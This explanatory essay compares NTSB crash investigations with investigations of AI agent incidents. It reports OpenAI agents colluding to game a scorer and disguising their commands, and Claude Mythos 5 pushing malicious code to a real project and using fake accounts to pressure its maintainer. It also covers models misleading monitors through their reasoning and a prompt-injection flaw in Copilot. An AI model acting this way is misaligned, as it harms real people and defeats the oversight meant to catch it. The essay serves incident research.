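Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did. It chose these by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have made the attack look more widespread than it was. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added a broader set based on use of the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

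To check that nothing important was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the message board's activity. However, both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so the check shows only that they were consistent with each other. The NTSB had no comparable check on the labels and predicted paths that Uber supplied after the Tempe crash.

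OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed to seven questions. These terms excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had recently argued that investigators should ask what "motives" lay behind such incidents and how those motives arose from training and deployment.

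OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this because it does not need an invitation to investigate.

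METR has since obtained wider access at Anthropic, which signed an agreement for METR to investigate separate incidents involving Claude, initially for eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the dates of those incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

### How METR inferred a motive

The investigators concluded from what the agents had written while working that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason for joining. Some agents wanted solutions to their own tasks, or credentials and computers that the group could share.

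The agents' situation supports this reading. Many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so there was nothing useful to steal. They also had the flags and only needed a way to make them look legitimate.

But many agents may have joined for another reason. Agents on the board received requests and assignments from other agents, and may have treated them as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. This question was outside the investigation's scope, although the answer would affect the remedy. OpenAI would need to change how it rewards agents for passing tests if they joined to cheat, but would need to teach them whose requests to refuse if they joined because another agent asked.

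Investigators might have separated the two by giving the same model a solvable task, or by hiding the requests from other agents, and counting how often it still joined. But about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR could not query, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the agents in the incident. One assistant missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and the assistant's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

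METR spot-checked the work but expected that errors remained, and it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it. METR called its answers preliminary and said it was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones. The counts and the order of events are probably the most reliable findings, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that sent them. The findings about motives depend much more on interpretation.

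### The AI Security Institute investigates its own test

On 28 July 2026, security staff at UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute had been challenging AI models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. A review of 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

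Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited users, for defensive security work. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny.

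The institute was independent of Anthropic, but it accepted that its own choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off their cyber safeguards. Cyber Daily reported that it had also configured the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, so these agents faced much the same problem as the ones in ExploitGym. The institute had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it had not thought that necessary.

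UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the institute's October study, which focuses on the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. The institute covered the security of its tests in a separate publication. This division is reasonable, but an outside body might have given the impossible task more weight as a cause. The institute also gave the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

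### Replaying the attack

In August the institute did not yet know when the agent had "understood it was taking real world action" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the test. If it attacked only because it had mistaken them for characters, correcting the mistake should have stopped it.

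Unlike METR, the institute could run the model again. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on a long task it periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary and let the model continue from there. Another AI model supplied realistic responses to its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

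They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16 in steps of two, for a total of 225 runs per model. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

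With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued preparing or carrying out the attack in every run.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25 runs, down from 25. They stress that the instruction did not always work, which is worrying. But it had a large effect, while facts about the victim had none. With so few runs, the true rate after the instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31% (a 95% confidence interval), but chance cannot plausibly explain the drop.

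Other models behaved similarly, though less consistently. In the main comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

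The institute also built 100 new simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each gave the model a cybersecurity task with a permitted target, and the researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
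| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

A low attack rate does not always mean the model was more careful. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often with a higher limit. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while the other models mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero may therefore reflect limited ability more than restraint.

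Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues think their data cannot show which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. They were, so it might behave differently on a real network.

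### From a changed frequency to a cause

A replay is like repeating the runaway truck's descent with a good slack adjuster, except that a language model's behaviour varies from run to run, so the investigator has to compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without the change. The replays here ruled out the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information about who the maintainer was.

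The three attacks in 25 runs do not show what inside the model produced them. An explicit order might have worked because training had taught Mythos 5 to obey instructions more reliably than to avoid harm, or because a prominent warning made the situation look like a test of obedience. The results are consistent with both explanations.

Järviniemi and colleagues propose that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it continue the task. They list 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a trap, although many human programmers keep such files. It also cited dates in 2026 as evidence of an artificial world, even though Anthropic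 had released the model in June 2026.

If Mythos 5 had just been bad at weighing evidence, some of its errors should have favored stopping. It also made such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did. In the replays with all 16 clarifications, the longer it worked on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. This is good evidence of a bias towards continuing, but calling the bias "motivated reasoning" does not yet explain it.

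The researchers suspect that models were rewarded in training for reaching conclusions that helped them finish tasks, whether or not those conclusions were true. They call their evidence indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. Testing this directly would mean training versions of the model with different rewards and replaying the attack on each, which would need Anthropic's cooperation.

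The measurements also depend on Opus 5, the AI model that classified the outputs and supplied the simulated world's responses. A consistent error by Opus 5 would affect all the rates. Opus 5 and most of the models it judged are made by Anthropic, so an independent classifier would have been a useful check.

### Whether written reasoning is a reliable record

Both investigations relied heavily on the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before it acts or answers. The model produces this text in the same way as any other, so it may leave out or misstate what determined the action, even though it looks like the record investigators at Mountain View lacked of why the software made each choice.

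The agents' reasoning was surprisingly candid in some respects. The agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote openly about cheating and faking their records, and METR found that they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. This is possibly because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. A model penalised for incriminating reasoning could learn to write more innocent reasoning without changing its behaviour. Developers can easily train on this reasoning by accident. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, exposed its reasoning to the code that calculated its rewards.

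A model's reasoning can also reveal more than its output. In tests published in April 2026, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning.

Omissions from the models' reasoning are harder to interpret. In the institute's replays, models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may not have considered harm, or may have considered it without writing it down. Similarly, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs on the 100 scenarios, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it described an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, so the higher figure does not prove that Mythos 5 had concealed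 a suspicion. It does show that a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it could not recognize one.

Models also often contradicted themselves in the transcripts, writing at one point that an internet service was real and at another that it was simulated, so an investigator could find a quotation for either view. Models can also write that they are in a simulation when the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI that this happened in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

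False reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as investigators. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning described the target as simulated and the attack as acceptable.

Investigators need to check even the record of an agent's actions. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. After Tempe, the Board had to consider whether Uber had left anything out of its data. METR had to consider the same about OpenAI, and also whether the agents had altered the data before anyone collected it.

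One way to test written reasoning is to change it and see whether the action changes too. The institute partly did this in its replays by editing a summary in which Mythos 5 had called real people "personas". The researchers removed that description and added 16 clarifications to the contrary, but the attack continued. The false statement in the summary was therefore not necessary for the attack to continue, although Mythos 5 sometimes made the same claim again in its new reasoning.

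## Why the crash reports explain more, and where they stop

The NTSB could report, for almost every moment of the Tempe crash, how Uber's software had classified Elaine Herzberg, what path it predicted for her, and the main rules that connected the two. Among the language-model cases, only Anthropic's account of its compiler fault is as complete, and that fault was in the software around the model. Five things might explain the difference: how the system is built, what it records, whether anyone can run the failure again, what powers the investigator has, and how clear the question is. The table compares seven cases on most of these.

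| Case | Readable values from inside the system | Failure run again with a change | Investigator with legal powers | How far the explanation got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Labels and predicted paths | Yes, by Uber | Yes | The rules for tracking, prediction and braking, but not the labels |
| Tesla, Williston | None for the truck | None reported | Yes | A kind of object the camera was likely to miss |
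| Tesla, Mountain View | The lane lines the car followed | None reported | Yes | What the car followed, but not why |
| Anthropic's compiler fault | Token probabilities | Yes, by Anthropic | No | The component, its error and the repair |
| OpenAI's flattering update | None published | None reported | No | A list of possible causes |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Messages and written reasoning | Not possible for METR | No | The order of events and a likely motive |
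| Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test | Written reasoning | Yes, by the institute | No | One possible cause ruled out |

Seven well-documented cases cannot settle the matter, but they are enough to rule out some simple answers.

### Labels that engineers defined

Uber's engineers divided the driving task between separate programs, and each program had to pass its result to the next in a form both could use. The classifier passed on one of four labels. Engineers had decided what each label meant and what the software would do with it. An investigator who finds "other" in the log, for example, can work out that the software predicted the object would stay still.

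A language model also works in stages, called layers, but each layer passes a list of thousands of numbers to the next. The numbers got their meaning through training, and no engineer wrote that meaning down. Even if a developer stored them all, an investigator looking at the file would not know what the model had inferred about the user.

AI agents are easier to follow than this suggests, because they write out their reasoning and commands between steps. But a readable value only helps if the investigator also knows how the next step uses it. At Tempe, a written rule specified this. In its notes, Mythos 5 clearly described the maintainer as a "persona", but the UK institute's replays showed that the attack did not depend on that description.

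A readable exchange between a driverless car and a person can help explain an incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

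The Board published this account within two months. Its investigation is still open, and it has not said why the assistant gave the wrong answer. But investigators could trace the error to that answer without examining a neural network, because the question and answer were both in plain English and the car moved off after receiving the answer.

### Records of a single event

A crash gives investigators a fixed point in time. In Tempe, they could line up the labels Uber's software gave the pedestrian, the Volvo's speed and the video of the operator's face against the moment of impact. Many language-model failures have no such moment. After OpenAI's update, its model gave many users flattering answers over several days, so OpenAI had to explain why such answers had become more common.

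Even a long, accurately timed log can leave out what investigators need. Tesla's data from Williston was timestamped from a satellite-based clock, and the NTSB found that the car's memory card normally kept such data for the life of the vehicle. But the log held only what Tesla's engineers had chosen to record, which did not include camera or radar data on the crossing trailer.

The records of the two Ford crashes in 2024 had more ordinary gaps. In San Antonio, the module meant to store data from Ford's BlueCruise system recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police photographs and video showed the car's hazard lights still flashing afterwards. The NTSB never found out why the module had failed. A separate system that sent data to Ford had stopped five and a half minutes before the impact.

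In Philadelphia the module did work, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last two seconds of data. At 72 mph that covers about 210 feet of road, too little for the Board to assess how the vehicle ahead had been moving.

AI agents leave much larger records than these cars do, yet METR was less sure why the Hugging Face agents had acted as they did than the Board was about Uber's braking. So the amount of data does not explain the difference in certainty, although a missing record can stop an investigation.

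### Running the failure again

Uber could test its new software against the Tempe crash because it had recorded the scene. It also had a known baseline for comparison, since the NTSB's automation report identifies the exact software version in the car. The rest of Uber's Volvo fleet was running the same version.

Recorded sensor data works for such a test only until the new software brakes. After that, the car would no longer be where it was in the recording, so the stored lidar readings would not match what its sensors would have picked up. Uber could use the recording to check whether the September 2018 version would recognise Herzberg, but it also needed a model of how the car would move to show that the car would then have avoided her. The simulated responses in the UK institute's replays served the same purpose.

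A language model is easier to rerun than a car in one respect, because its input is mostly text, which anyone can copy exactly. Nobody can recreate the sunlight and traffic on Highway 101 on the morning of the Mountain View crash. But the model has to be available, and for most of the Hugging Face agents it was not. Chance also affects a model's output, so investigators need many runs where one might be enough for ordinary software.

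Investigators learned most about causes in the table's three cases with a new run, but the kind of answer differed. Anthropic's engineers could follow a wrong number through the compiler's code. The UK institute's researchers reported that an explicit instruction prevented most of the attacks, which shows that the instruction matters but not how it works inside the model.

### Legal powers and the public docket

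Despite its legal powers, the Board could not explain the steering at Mountain View. It could subpoena Tesla's records, but a subpoena only obtains what exists, and quite possibly nobody at Tesla knew why the software had selected those lines. Anthropic's account of its server faults went deeper because its engineers had the code and could change one thing at a time until the error went away.

Legal powers have more effect on which failures the public hears about. Anthropic chose to publish, and a company will find it easier to be open about a compiler fault than about something that makes its product look dangerous. OpenAI let METR investigate but set limits on the investigation. Uber could not have limited the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash.

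The docket also lets other people check the work, as the safety engineers who criticised Uber's tracking rule did. NHTSA can order carmakers to report crashes, but outsiders can't check those reports as easily because the agency publishes them with parts blacked out. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes an investigation that had to identify three fatal crashes from these redacted records.

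Carmakers' crash reports to NHTSA can also be incomplete. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes under the agency's rule for partial automation, about 85% of the total. Most other companies reported fewer than 32 each. The NTSB thought differences between the systems could not explain such a large gap. Tesla's cars usually notify the company of a crash automatically, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later.

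Even Tesla's method can miss crashes. Senator Markey's office warned in a 2026 letter that Tesla's published safety figures for Full Self-Driving may undercount the most serious crashes, because the company sometimes receives no data from the car. His office said this had reportedly happened in multiple fatal crashes.

### How clear the question is

A failure to brake is easy to define. The car needed to lose a certain amount of speed within a certain distance, and it didn't. METR had to explain why agents had joined an attack, which is harder to settle because the possible motives overlap.

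This probably makes crashes easier to explain, but a clear question can still go unanswered. The Board's staff could not say exactly why one car steered left, even though that question is as clear as any in the Tempe investigation.

The Tempe investigators also asked why the operator kept looking down at her phone. The Board's answer, automation complacency, was useful because it pointed to practical measures such as putting a second person in the car. But it explains the mechanism no better than METR's account of the agents does. People tend to accept it as a full explanation because nobody expects investigators to trace a decision through a human brain.

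Investigators can sometimes replace a question about motive with one they can test, as the UK institute did in its replays. This produced less than a full explanation, but the result was much firmer than one based on reading the transcripts.

### The part the Board did not explain

In the Tempe investigation, the Board showed what Uber's software did each time the classifier changed the label, but not why the classifier changed it. The Board explained only the steps that engineers had written as rules.

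One objection is that the real contrast may be between hand-written and learned parts, and that it makes little difference whether they are in a car or a chatbot. The cases support this, since Anthropic fully explained a hand-written fault in a chatbot service, while the Board failed to explain a Tesla fault that was very probably learned. The Uber car of 2018 had a lot of hand-written software between its classifier and its brakes, whereas the learned part of a chatbot produces nearly all of the behaviour people complain about.

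The objection is right about explanation, but engineers may be able to make the whole system safer without explaining a learned part. Uber's new rule kept an object's earlier positions even when the classifier changed its label. This protects against any error that changes the label, including ones nobody has seen yet. Training the classifier on more pictures of people pushing bicycles would have helped it recognize them, but perhaps not someone pushing a shopping trolley.

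It is hard to know whether such a repair has worked. Uber's own simulation did not isolate the effect of the new rule. In a more recent case, Waymo had updated the software in its whole affected fleet by 17 November 2025 to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses, and it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles the next month. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported.

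Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its earlier inquiry came after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the agency's filing. This does not prove the update was useless. The total is not public, the cars may have driven much farther after the update than before, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the update was adequate.

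The January incident in Austin was among those that happened after the update. The car had already stopped when a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. Fixing how the car recognises buses could easily leave that weakness in place, so Waymo would also have needed to know about the remote assistant's role.

Developers can protect people from AI agents in a similar way. The UK institute could have prevented Mythos 5's attack by keeping the test network off the internet, without understanding anything about the model. This works less well for a chatbot that flatters its users, because the text itself is the problem. A filter that recognised flattery would probably have to be another learned component, which would make errors too.

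### End-to-end driving systems

Rules can make up for an unexplained network only if there are rules between the network and the brakes. An end-to-end driving system may have very few. Its developers train one large network, or several joined together, to turn camera images into a planned path or into steering and braking, largely by imitating human drivers. The system doesn't have to label an object "bicycle" and pass that label to a rule. If such a car had killed Herzberg, investigators might have had the input images, the output commands, and little in between that an engineer had defined.

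Tesla moved in this direction with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which it released widely in 2024. The company described it as a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code.

Developers can also train an end-to-end network to label objects, for instance to display surrounding traffic on the driver's screen. Investigators would want those labels but would have to use them carefully, because the steering need not depend on them. The screen might show a cyclist while the planned path runs straight through the cyclist's position. An agent's written reasoning is limited as evidence in the same way, because the agent's actions need not depend on it.

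NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) contains the most detailed recent federal findings on Full Self-Driving. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. The software relies on cameras alone and is supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog impairs their view and warn the driver. In these crashes, it did not detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in which the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

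Losing track of a vehicle after detecting it is a different failure from never detecting it, and the two may need different fixes. NHTSA does not say which happened in which crash. Its wording suggests that Tesla's software still kept some record of the vehicles it had detected, and therefore that some readable values remained.

Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the visibility check might have affected three of the nine crashes. Uber's claim about Tempe was much more specific and included a label, a distance and a time at which braking would have started. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released its update or which cars had it. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA thought this could have led to under-reporting.

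End-to-end design does not explain all of this. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, probably before that car could have had version 12, and NHTSA does not discuss how Tesla built the network. Gaps in a company's crash records can occur with any kind of software. Still, a federal agency with legal powers published far less about how the software failed in these crashes than the Board had published about Uber's software seven years earlier.

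Other questions, such as how far a pedal was pressed, are easy to answer whatever kind of software is driving. After the fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, investigators recovered data showing that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it hit a house, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Tesla, which the Board expelled from the Mountain View investigation, is a party to this one. The Board has not yet determined the probable cause.

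### Tracing a model's internal steps

Researchers have begun to find readable values inside learned systems that nobody deliberately put there. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using units that each respond to one recognisable idea. In the steps between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin", they found units for Texas. When they suppressed those and activated units for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

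For this one sentence, they had a named value in the middle of the process and evidence that the next step depended on it, which is close to what the Board had at Tempe. They could also change the value directly and see the result, which the Board could not do.

The method is not yet reliable enough for most investigations. The researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours, and an agent's transcript can be tens of thousands of times longer. The second network is also only an approximation, so it may leave out the part of the calculation that mattered.

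Anthropic's later method led researchers to faulty training data that could explain the unexpected replies in Russian. Its written descriptions are quicker to read, but they are not always true. For now, such methods are probably best for suggesting a cause that investigators can then test another way.

These methods also require the investigator to have the model itself. They might have helped explain Uber's classifier if someone had rerun the network on the lidar readings from the crash and examined what changed inside it as the label switched.

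### What agent incident records should contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) builds on methods that investigators use for human error in aviation and other industries. It divides possible causes into three groups: the system, such as its training data or standing instructions; the situation, such as an unclear task or a web page with hidden commands; and the agent's own errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The paper uses these last four terms to describe behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

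To tell the causes apart, investigators need three kinds of information:

- activity logs, with everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including its written reasoning and the times
- documents about the system, with the exact version, the settings, and a list of recent changes to the training and the code
- details of each tool the agent used, including what it allowed the agent to do, what state it was in before and after, and any errors.

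The paper separates what a company should put in a report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks for it. Full logs contain users' private messages, so the report could include a redacted version of the logs.

The EchoLeak security flaw shows why the public record is not enough. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, which could make the assistant reveal that user's confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft repaired it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or had recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway. These two causes would need different repairs, so an outsider could not judge whether Microsoft had addressed the right one.

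How long companies keep their logs matters as much as what the logs contain. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for some customers. Ford took about a month to learn of the crash in Philadelphia, and a 30-day limit would have erased the Williston evidence before the NTSB heard of that crash. Ezell and colleagues accept a short default period to protect privacy, but want companies to extend it when an incident needs investigation or when agents do riskier work, such as handling money.

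They also recommend that investigators of serious incidents get access to the same version of the model, running in the same conditions. This is probably their most important request, because no log can replace a model that the company has deleted or locked away. A company that keeps the model and the complete input does not need to store the billions of numbers the model calculates during an incident, because it can recalculate them with very little difference.

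METR had neither the use of the main model nor an account of its training, the two items on the list that would have helped most to determine the Hugging Face agents' motive.

A later proposal, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), treats an agent incident as the whole path leading to the harmful state. It adds the agent's memory to the record, since agents can store notes and act on them much later. Investigators would need each version of those notes and the origin of any outside data the agent took in. The proposal also calls for tamper-resistant records of changes to memory, a sensible precaution after the Hugging Face attack, where some agents disguised their commands. According to the paper, nobody has yet worked out how to collect and store all this efficiently.

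### Whether the law gives investigators access

The NTSB's legal powers apply to transport accidents, so it could investigate a crash in which a language model was helping to control the vehicle, but not a case in which one broke into a website. No US law in force gives any agency the same combination of powers, independence and public evidence for AI incidents in general.

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. This requirement does not give officials the right to examine the model or take the logs.

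The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that a draft of the code of practice accompanying the Act called for the chain of events and a "root cause analysis", although the EU had not explained how to carry one out. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents from these developers and evaluate their models, with access to the source code if necessary.

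This is the closest thing to the Board's powers, but the Commission's job is to decide whether a company has broken the law. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while the Board cannot fine anyone. A company facing a fine has good reason to volunteer as little as possible. The Act also does not require the Commission to publish its evidence in anything like a docket.

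It is also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model during a test that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, and lawyers could argue about whether the exemption covers that test. In the United States, an outside investigator still needs the company's invitation, as METR did at both OpenAI and Anthropic.
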